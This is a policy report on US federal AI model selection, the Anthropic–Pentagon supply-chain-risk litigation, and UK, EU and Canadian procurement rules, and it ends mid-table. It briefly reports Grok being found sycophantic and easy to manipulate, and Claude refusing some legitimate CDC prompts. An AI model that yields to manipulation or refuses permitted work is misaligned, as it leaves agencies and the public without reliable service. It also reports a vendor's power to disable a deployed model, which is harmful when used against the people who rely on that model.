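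In September 2025, GSA announced that agencies could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 each until March 2027, the longest AI deal it had offered under OneGov. GSA described Grok as the last frontier model to join its range, so one ordinary reason for the White House's interest may be that it wanted every leading American model on the list. In the announcement, Musk thanked "President Trump and his administration".

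### GSA's findings and the missing model on USAi

In the meantime, GSA's safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias and tried to reproduce the behaviour behind the July scandal. A GSA official told FedScoop that, based on the results, the agency had decided Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*). The official didn't say the same about Grok 3, which was already on sale.

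In early August, GSA's chief AI officer described evaluating the two models as a future step. Grok returned to the schedule at the end of that month, and the favourable result became public only in late September. GSA hasn't said whether it finished its tests before putting Grok back on sale.

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that GSA staff had circulated a report to senior officials that flagged safety problems with Grok. The article quoted the report as describing "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Unnamed sources said that the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, and that the agency considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, according to Futurism's *Dark Horse*.

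The two assessments don't necessarily conflict. GSA tests models with and without standing instructions, so Grok 4 could behave acceptably with good instructions and badly without them. For a public service, bad behavior without instructions would be a reason to test the finished chatbot harder, particularly against users who try to manipulate it, but not automatically a reason to rule Grok out.

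GSA seems to have been more cautious about adding models to its own platform, USAi, than to its price list. Grok was not on USAi when the platform opened and was still missing in February 2026, largely because of safety concerns, according to the Journal's sources. They also said that GSA officials had been told to add xAI's logo to the site. Anyone with access could see that the site displayed the logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

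Gruenbaum replied that GSA had evaluated xAI's models rigorously, followed established procedures and decided to keep them on the schedule. Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Journal.

The Journal's sources described similar doubts elsewhere. They said that a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 had found security concerns particular to Grok, and that the Pentagon under Biden had declined to use it. They also said that Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had resigned partly over safety. When asked, Johnson pointed to a public post that praised his team. The sources weren't uniformly hostile to Grok, and said it imitated adversaries well in war games.

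### From realfood.gov to America.gov

On the weekend of February 7–8, 2026, realfood.gov, the Trump administration's site for its new dietary guidelines, began inviting visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food." After reporters sent questions that Monday, the site's operators replaced "Grok" with "AI", but the link still led to grok.com, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk's Grok*.

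Visitors could ask only a few questions before Grok prompted them to sign up. At busy times it offered "higher priority access" to people who signed up, and its paid plans cost up to $300 a month. xAI could also train its models on visitors' conversations unless they changed a setting, which required an account. An agency that bought a chatbot under GSA's later contract clause could stop the vendor from training on its data, but linking to one doesn't give the government that control.

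A White House official said that people could use any AI model they chose, and that realfood.gov linked to the public version of Grok, "which is also an approved government tool". That approval is weak support for the link, because GSA had considered whether federal staff could use Grok within its guidelines, while realfood.gov sent families to a consumer product with different terms. The White House and the two departments involved didn't answer when asked whether there was a contract, why they had chosen Grok, or what would keep its answers accurate. xAI didn't respond either.

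Nextgov/FCW also asked Grok, which suggested that it was a good ideological fit for the health secretary. That answer isn't evidence, because a chatbot has no access to what officials were thinking.

In August 2025, more than 30 advocacy groups wrote to OMB that Grok's inaccurate and biased answers contradicted Trump's own rules on neutral AI, FedScoop reported. They wrote again after the $0.42 deal. In February 2026, after Grok had generated sexualised images of women and children, they sent a third letter asking OMB to bar it from federal systems. In Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, J.B. Branch, who works on technology for the group, blamed "political favoritism for Elon Musk" for Grok's continued use.

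Branch makes a legal argument in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that doesn't depend on favouritism. OMB expects agencies to keep reassessing AI and to stop using it when they can't reduce its risks enough. Branch argues that the images were a foreseeable failure, so agencies should suspend Grok until they have reviewed it. He answers the objection that all models have flaws by saying that problems elsewhere don't excuse this one. That is a fair answer when an agency is deciding whether a model is acceptable at all, but an agency choosing a model for a service has to compare the flaws of several. Neither the groups nor the government has published that comparison.

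The administration then expanded its use of Grok. In February 2026, the Pentagon reportedly agreed to use it in classified systems, which led Warren to ask what testing the department had done. In September, the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, on the same terms as ChatGPT. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* that both were cleared to handle sensitive but unclassified information.

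America.gov followed on September 29. GSA operates the site, which answers questions using content from about 29,000 government websites, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. Scribner (2026) observed in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that the site doesn't prominently name its models. The public learned which models it used when Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, said in a television interview that it ran on Gemini and Grok. He called the companies "great partners behind the scenes", according to International Business Times' *The Trump Administration Launched An AI-Powered America.gov* (2026). His remarks don't explain why the government picked these two models or which questions each one answers.

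Gebbia leads the National Design Studio, the White House team that built America.gov and realfood.gov. He joined the board of Tesla, Musk's car company, in 2022 and was standing for re-election when he took the government job in August 2025, according to Fintool's *Joe Gebbia*. In 2024 he left a Tesla board committee because he worried that critics would use his friendship with Musk to attack the committee's independence, he told Levy (2024) in *Tesla director Gebbia says he discussed selling house to Musk*.

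The friendship alone wouldn't trigger section 208, but a seat on Tesla's board could if Tesla itself stood to gain from the government's use of Grok. Whether the law restricted Gebbia's work on America.gov would depend on his role in choosing the models, the ties to Tesla he still had by then, and any waiver that covered them. None of this shows that he acted improperly, but an agency can answer such questions in advance by publishing a waiver or a recusal.

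### Donations from other AI companies and their leaders

Musk is far from the only donor in the industry. Election filings and the donors' own statements document these gifts.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Efforts to elect Trump in 2024 | At least $250 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, in 2025 | $25 million |
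| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Trump's 2025 inaugural fund | $1 million |
| Google, Amazon and Meta | Trump's 2025 inaugural fund | $1 million each |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, in 2026 | $20 million |

These gifts don't closely match the government's choices. The Brockmans gave 25 times as much as Google, but America.gov uses Gemini, not ChatGPT. Anthropic funded a cause that many of Trump's allies oppose, and GSA still renewed the company's discount deal in October 2026. But Musk spent so much more than anyone else that these cases can't rule out an effect from his spending. With only a handful of vendors, all selling capable models, nobody can separate the influence of a donation from the quality of a product by comparing donations with government choices.

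Donations may also matter because they give the donor access. In December 2025, Trump reportedly spent hours in the Oval Office with Musk talking to Grok and was impressed. Few vendors get to demonstrate a product to the president for that long. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cited reports of the meeting in a letter to Trump and warned him that his prompts and Grok's answers were presidential records that he had to preserve. The reports don't connect the meeting to the choice of Grok for America.gov nine months later.

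### A British comparison

In the UK, the Business Appointment Rules require former ministers to seek advice before taking a job in their first two years out of office. Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. The committee that advised on such jobs at the time recognised that people might see the Anthropic job as giving the company unfair access. It told Sunak not to lobby the government for Anthropic, or advise the company on winning government contracts, until two years after he left office.

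In January 2026, the UK government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers on GOV.UK, its main public website. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak had already joined Anthropic, but the known facts suggest that his role there did not drive the choice. His political opponents were in power, and they had signed a cooperation agreement with the company eight months before he joined it.

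The rule has limits. The committee couldn't punish a former minister who ignored its advice, and the government abolished the committee days after it published its advice to Sunak. Its work on ministers passed to the prime minister's ethics adviser. The two-year period also let George Osborne, who left the Treasury in 2016, join OpenAI in December 2025 without asking anyone. But the British system put Sunak's job and its conditions on the public record before the contract, while Americans learned about Hayes's xAI shares only from records that a news site obtained.

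### What would show that a tie decided the choice?

The most convincing evidence that a tie decided the choice would be a dated comparison in which another model did better on the service's own questions, followed by a decision to use the weaker model because an official with a tie to its maker insisted. A message linking the choice to a donation or a shareholding would also be strong evidence, as would sworn testimony from someone present when the decision was made. A friendship and a large donation followed by a favourable decision justify asking questions, but the same sequence could occur if the vendor had won on merit.

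Gruenbaum's email comes closest to showing that ties decided a choice. It is good evidence that GSA relisted Grok because the White House asked, and GSA hadn't announced at the time that Grok had passed its tests. But the email doesn't show why the White House asked. It also concerns a price list, and agencies still had to decide whether to order Grok.

No publicly known email or other document shows that a tie to Musk decided the choice of model for realfood.gov or America.gov, or that officials compared Grok with other models and found it better. Without evidence of such a comparison, the administration can't rebut the charge of favouritism. It could do so quite easily if it had test results for Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and Claude on the questions people ask America.gov.

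Some of the missing records probably exist. Warren asked the Pentagon for its communications with Musk and xAI and for details of its tests, and similar requests to GSA could cover the public sites. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask GSA for its records on America.gov, though it may withhold internal deliberations and vendors' trade secrets. GSA's inspector general has a right to see all its records, but the White House, where the National Design Studio works, has no inspector general.

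## Can the government exclude a vendor over the limits it sets on its model?

Officials can distort the choice of a model by excluding a vendor as well as by favouring one. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. A federal court in California has since blocked that ban, but an appeals court in Washington has upheld a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's systems. A civilian agency can therefore still choose Claude for a public service.

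### Why model makers limit what customers do

A developer's usage policy partly reflects what it knows about its model's weaknesses. Anthropic's policy rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The company also has moral reasons for its limits, and told the court that dropping the ones it considers essential would contradict its values.

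Anthropic also limits the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions and by running safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic can enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon only through the contract.

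Civilian agencies that use a commercial model are more exposed to its developer's limits. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But a public chatbot running on that model might not have answered people's questions about a disease. An agency has to test for such refusals, whatever its contract permits.

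Usage policies also differ between vendors, while the law is the same for all of them. An agency that switches models may find that the new developer forbids something the old one allowed.

### From a contract negotiation to a government-wide ban

Anthropic let its military customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those limits for about two years and gave the company a top-secret facility clearance.

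In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked for a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law hadn't anticipated how AI would change surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

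Mistrust also grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the executive's questioning raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

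On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet national defence needs. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26.

Trump announced his ban the next afternoon and allowed a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

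| Date in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws; the company received notice on March 4 |
| March 5 or 6 (the two courts give different dates) | The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 9 | Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
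| March 26 | Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and one of the designations |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and granted a permanent injunction |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

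The rehearing request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

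### How quickly did civilian agencies give up Claude?

On the day of Trump's announcement, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi and declared that it "stands with the President". Many other agencies acted within a week.

| Agency | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | February 27 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model | February 28 |
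| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Announced that it would disable Claude; told staff to identify alternatives | By March 2 |
| Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use; removed Claude from its systems | Week of March 2 |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude until it received further guidance | March 3 |
| Commerce | Several offices removed Anthropic's products | Early March |

Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that the Social Security Administration took part.

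These agencies could evidently take a model away from their staff within days, but replacing it may have taken longer. Judge Lin's order doesn't identify a public-facing service that ran on Claude, the models agencies chose instead, or the cost of switching. HHS asked its employees to "understand dependencies" only after the ban, which suggests it had no complete list of the systems that relied on Claude.

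The ban also lasted only 27 days before Judge Lin blocked it. Her order didn't require any agency to go back to Claude, but it removed the pressure to find a permanent replacement. Civilian agencies probably had little to replace, since few entries in the 2025 AI inventory mentioned Claude. Staff who used Claude on USAi could switch to the Google and Meta models on the same site.

The Pentagon's timetable suggests that switching takes longer when a model is built into other systems. Although Hegseth was furious with Anthropic, he wanted it to continue service for up to six months to allow "a seamless transition". That is six times the 30-day minimum overlap in GSA's contract clause for replacing a major version of a model. The comparison is rough, because military systems need more security checks than most public chatbots, and changing vendors takes more work than upgrading. But an agency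 that loses its vendor may need far longer than 30 days.

Contractors faced a similar problem. Trade associations told the court that their members had to rework products they sold to the government, and that some didn't know what to do about work they had already produced with Claude's help. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. So a contractor can change the model behind a government service, though Judge Lin doesn't say how long the switch took or whether the answers got better or worse.

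HHS later gave Anthropic a contract without competition, according to FedScoop. The department may have preferred Claude or found it too much trouble to switch. Telling which would require both a comparison of models and a record of what switching involved.

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth used two laws that define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress first passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a company, the defense secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered.

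Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. A company normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but the government can skip this step in urgent cases. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the company then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit.

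| Issue | Judge Lin (section 3252) | D.C. Circuit majority (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Does an open refusal of contract terms count as a risk? | No, the law targets covert acts such as sabotage | Yes, if the company's limits can stop the product from working as the government wants |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
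| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Did the Pentagon consider milder measures? | Nothing in the record showed that it had | Hegseth could reasonably choose "a clean break" |

The first disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. The second is about the facts and is harder to reconcile. Judge Lin relied on the language of the announcements and on a memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also cited an email he sent the company on March 4, a day after the designation, in which he wrote that "we are very close here". An official who believed that Anthropic might sabotage military software probably wouldn't have been so eager to sign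 a contract with it.

The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, and Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term is a plausible reason for doing that. The refusal doesn't explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why defence contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorised the order to contractors.

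The courts also weighed the technical risk differently. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The D.C. Circuit majority was less reassured, because Anthropic trains its limits into every new model and the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority also noted that such limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

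That reasoning could apply well beyond the military. Developers of commercial models also train them to refuse certain requests, and they usually have more control over a model on their own servers than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. The heads of civilian agencies can also use Section 4713, but they would still have to show that excluding a vendor was necessary to protect national security, which would be difficult for a chatbot that explains food aid.

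Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress didn't mean it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

### Other ways to drop a vendor

Federal officials have more familiar tools for ending a relationship with a company, along with one that isn't a purchasing power at all.

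| Tool | When the government may use it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | When ending the contract serves the government's interest; it pays for work done and needn't prove fault | One contract |
| Suspension | When it has adequate evidence of serious misconduct and needs to act at once | New federal contracts, temporarily |
| Debarment | After a conviction or civil judgment for an offence such as fraud, or when the evidence of other serious misconduct or failure to perform is strong enough | New federal contracts, usually for up to three years |
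| Export controls | When national security or foreign policy calls for limits on a technology | Transfers to other countries or to foreign nationals |

Termination for convenience is the best way for an agency to handle a disagreement over contract terms. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and Judge Lin left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Under the Constitution, however, an agency generally can't end a contract to punish a company for what it says in public.

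The government's lawyers objected that ending its own contracts wouldn't keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. Judge Lin replied that purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with debarred companies. Those rules only partly address the objection, because they exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard commercial model. A better solution would be for the Pentagon to list unacceptable models in each contract.

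Debarment would have been hard to justify, since turning down a contract term isn't misconduct. Officials may debar a company only to protect the government, not to punish the company, and they must give it a chance to respond. Trump's ban had much the same effect as a permanent debarment, without going through that process.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's October analysis of federal AI licensing. Export controls can take a model away from customers who have no dispute with its maker, though the controls aren't meant for choosing suppliers. They are also difficult to challenge, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. An agency whose chatbot depended on a withdrawn model could have lost the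 chatbot for almost three weeks, unless it had already tested a second model.

### Why GSA can still sell Claude

On October 27, 2026, a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion, GSA announced a new discount agreement for Claude. The agreement is legally compatible with the exclusion because the exclusion covers the Pentagon's systems, while Judge Lin's injunction prevents civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. FedScoop described Anthropic's relationship with the rest of the government as apparently solid.

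The government had begun working with Anthropic again long before the agreement. In April, senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration on Mythos, the company's new model with advanced cybersecurity skills. According to news reports that month, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were already deploying it. Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

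Companies that sell to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies have a harder decision. The Justice Department told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But those assurances concerned the section 3252 designation, which Judge Lin has since set aside, so a contractor shouldn't assume they also apply under section 4713.

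Salesforce has handled the problem with a setting that disables Claude for the Pentagon. A smaller company might find it cheaper to remove Claude from its product for every customer. A civilian agency that uses the product to answer questions about benefits would then lose access to Claude through that product because of a dispute about weapons, even though the agency is free to choose Claude.

### Who should decide which lawful uses are acceptable?

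The government's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the public doesn't elect the managers of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit majority took this view when it wrote that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

There is also a practical argument that a commander can't rely on a tool if using it in an emergency might depend on a phone call to the supplier. Michael recalled that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. The same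 concern applies to a civilian service, such as a disaster helpline that has to keep answering during a hurricane.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline to sell something it considers unsafe. The company knows how its model fails, it stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could buy from its competitors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company's rehearing request argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Judge Henderson expected whichever company replaced Anthropic to face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label.

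Developers' fear of punishment could also mean that civilian agencies learn less about the models they buy. Suppose a developer knows that its model often misreads medical evidence and wants to forbid agencies from using it to decide disability claims. If the developer expects officials to treat such a limit as disloyalty, it may leave the limit out and hope the agency's own tests reveal the problem.

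Both sides accept that the government can buy from another vendor, but they disagree about what else it may do to a company that refuses its request. An agency can avoid much of this conflict if its solicitation lists the uses it needs and asks each bidder which ones its policy forbids. A vendor that won't allow an essential use then loses that contract but can still compete for the next one.

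## What do the UK, the EU, Canada and Australia require?

Public bodies in the UK, the EU, Canada and Australia can buy many of the same models as US agencies. None of the four has a binding rule on how to compare models. The UK requires public bodies to publish the most about individual tools, Canada scores the risk of automated decisions, and Australia has a standard contract clause that stops a vendor from swapping the model without permission. The EU's main duties for public bodies won't apply until December 2027.

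Two imaginary services, a tool that scores disability claims and a benefits chatbot, help show how the requirements differ. A US agency should treat the scoring tool as high-impact but might not have to treat the chatbot that way.

### Buying a model under UK law

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 covers larger public purchases that began on or after February 24, 2025. A department must choose the "most advantageous tender", the offer that best meets the award criteria it announced. The department chooses the criteria, which must be clear, measurable and relevant to the contract. When buying a chatbot, it could give half the marks for accuracy on the department's own test questions, or it could leave that accuracy out of the scoring.

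Under the Act, a buyer can't normally specify a brand unless it has no other way to make its needs understood, and even then it must consider equivalents. So a department would usually describe what the chatbot has to do and let each bidder pick the model.

Departments must also keep records that explain the main decisions behind an award, and tell bidders how their offers scored. This duty is stronger than anything in OMB's AI memoranda. But the records explain why one bid beat another, and a bid includes price, staff and support as well as the model. If every bidder used GPT, the records could be complete without mentioning another model.

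Official advice on AI in bids adds little. The UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement note for central government, mainly concerns suppliers' use of chatbots to write bids. It includes a sample question about whether the service itself will use AI, and how. A bidder might name its model in its answer, but buyers shouldn't score answers to the sample questions. They can score answers to their own questions about AI if the tender documents explain how.

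The note is more useful on AI built into another product. In its example, an authority buys a video-conferencing system that can also transcribe meetings. The authority will probably want a contract that stops the supplier from training AI on the recordings without written approval.

Other guidance is sensible but too general to settle a choice between, for example, Claude and Gemini. The Office for AI's 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* advise buyers to describe the challenge instead of a specific solution, and to avoid "black box" algorithms and vendor lock-in. The ten principles in the government's 2025 AI Playbook include using the right tool for the job and involving purchasing staff from the start.

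The UK government has also signed memoranda of understanding with AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. These aren't legally binding, so a department that wants ChatGPT still has to buy it under the ordinary procurement rules. However, the government's talks with these companies could influence what officials later ask for. The Procurement Act requires buyers to make sure that a company they consulted before a competition doesn't gain an unfair advantage from the consultation.

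### What UK departments must assess and publish

UK agencies have no general duty to carry out an AI impact assessment before launching a service. Data protection law requires an assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, and equality law requires public bodies to consider how a service affects groups such as disabled people. The claims tool would almost certainly need a data protection assessment, but a chatbot that collects no personal data might not.

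Data protection law also has special rules for decisions that a machine makes entirely on its own. The regulator published updated draft guidance on these rules on March 31, 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026). A department may fall outside the rules if a member of staff really makes the final decision.

The UK goes further than the others on publication. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), central government bodies must publish a record, or show how they plan to, for any tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect or interacts directly with the public (UK Government, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*). Both the claims tool and the chatbot would need a record.

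Unlike OMB's inventory form, the standard's template has fields for the model's name and version. Other fields cover the supplier, how the department bought the tool, and what alternatives it considered. But a department can describe the alternatives in one sentence, and may compare the tool with paper forms instead of other models.

The UK government began making the standard mandatory in phases in March 2024, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Departments were slow to comply, and by January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee could find only 33 published records. Because the duty comes from government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, the public has little means of enforcing it.

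The requirement also covers only central government. Councils are merely recommended to publish records, though some do, including Camden Council in London, which published one for a tool that identifies tenants falling behind on rent. Police forces aren't bound either. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a 2024 information request listed only two police records.

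### The EU's duties on public bodies

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, so it would normally cover the claims tool. Before using such a system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment has to set out:

- how and for how long the body will use the system
- who it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
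- how people will oversee it
- what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The body then reports the results to a national regulator. It must also register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. It can't use a high-risk system that the provider should have registered but hasn't. None of these rules requires the body to say which other systems it considered.

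These duties haven't started yet. The Council of the EU adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on June 29, 2026, after the European Parliament endorsed them, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments postponed the rules until December 2, 2027 for uses such as deciding benefits, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A public body that launches the claims tool in early 2027 will therefore do so before the AI Act requires the assessment, though data protection law already applies.

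As in the US, the rules that apply depend on what the software is for. The chatbot would probably fall outside the high-risk rules if it only explained the benefit, though its provider would have to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. If it also judged whether each person qualified, it would be much closer to the claims tool.

### What EU buyers can learn about a model

The AI Act has also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer must give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.

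How much of this reaches a public body depends on how it gets the model. If its own staff build a chatbot on the model, it should get the documentation. If it buys a finished chatbot, the documentation goes to the company that built the chatbot, and the public body has to ask for it in the contract. For high-risk systems, the Act will also require a written agreement between the system's provider and its component suppliers that gives the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply.

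EU officials and outside experts have written model contract clauses for public buyers, with a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses cover matters such as documentation, human oversight and risk management, but buyers don't have to use them. Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar, calls the March 2025 update "really minor" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* and complains that the official commentary gives buyers little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract. This is a problem for a small town council, the kind of buyer most likely to need ready-made terms.

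The EU's procurement directive governs the choice between bids. As in the UK, the buyer sets criteria related to the contract, and it must explain its choice in a written report. The buyer can make accuracy the most important criterion or leave it out.

A preference for European suppliers would affect the choice of model more directly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to revise the purchasing rules so that buyers could favour European products in certain strategic sectors. The Commission's non-binding Apply AI strategy, from October 2025, encourages public bodies to buy European AI, particularly open-source AI. An international agreement still requires EU buyers to treat American bidders equally on many contracts.

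A binding preference would presumably help Mistral, the French developer, but "European" AI would be as hard to define as "American" AI.

### Canada's rules for automated decisions

Canada has had binding rules on automated decisions for longer than most countries. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal systems that make, or help make, an administrative decision about a client. This scope is broader than the American "principal basis" test, and it clearly includes the claims tool, even if an employee always makes the final decision.

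The chatbot probably isn't covered if it only gives general information. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system must make or support an administrative decision, which is one that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. A department could reasonably argue that explaining the rules neither makes nor supports such a decision.

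Before launching a covered system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the results. It must also test the data and the underlying model for unintended bias, offer people a way to challenge decisions, and publish information on how well the system works. One assessment published by the Government of Canada covers a machine-learning model that helps Employment Insurance officers prioritise cases. It lists random manual spot checks among the safeguards.

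The directive also affects contracts. As it stood in April 2024, a department using proprietary software had to receive and keep every released version of the components it used. The government also had to retain the right to access and test the system, or have outsiders do so, for audits, investigations and court cases. These terms suit ordinary software better than hosted models, because OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to hand over copies of their models. In its 2026 guidance on the AIA, the Secretariat still tells departments to get legal advice on whether trade secrets or licences could stop them testing a system.

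Canada's purchasing department also keeps a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers. The list covers companies, not individual models, so, like GSA's price list, it doesn't show how well a model answers questions.

### A worked example of the Canadian score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The following risk scores for the claims tool are invented for this example.

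| Risk area | Maximum score | Claims tool |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 24 |
| **Total** | **169** | **92** |

The tool scores 92 out of 169, or 54%. This percentage determines its impact level, which determines what the department must do. The requirements below are from the April 2024 text of the directive.

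| Level | Score | Outside review | Who makes the final decision? | Who must approve the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | Nobody in particular |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may | Nobody in particular |
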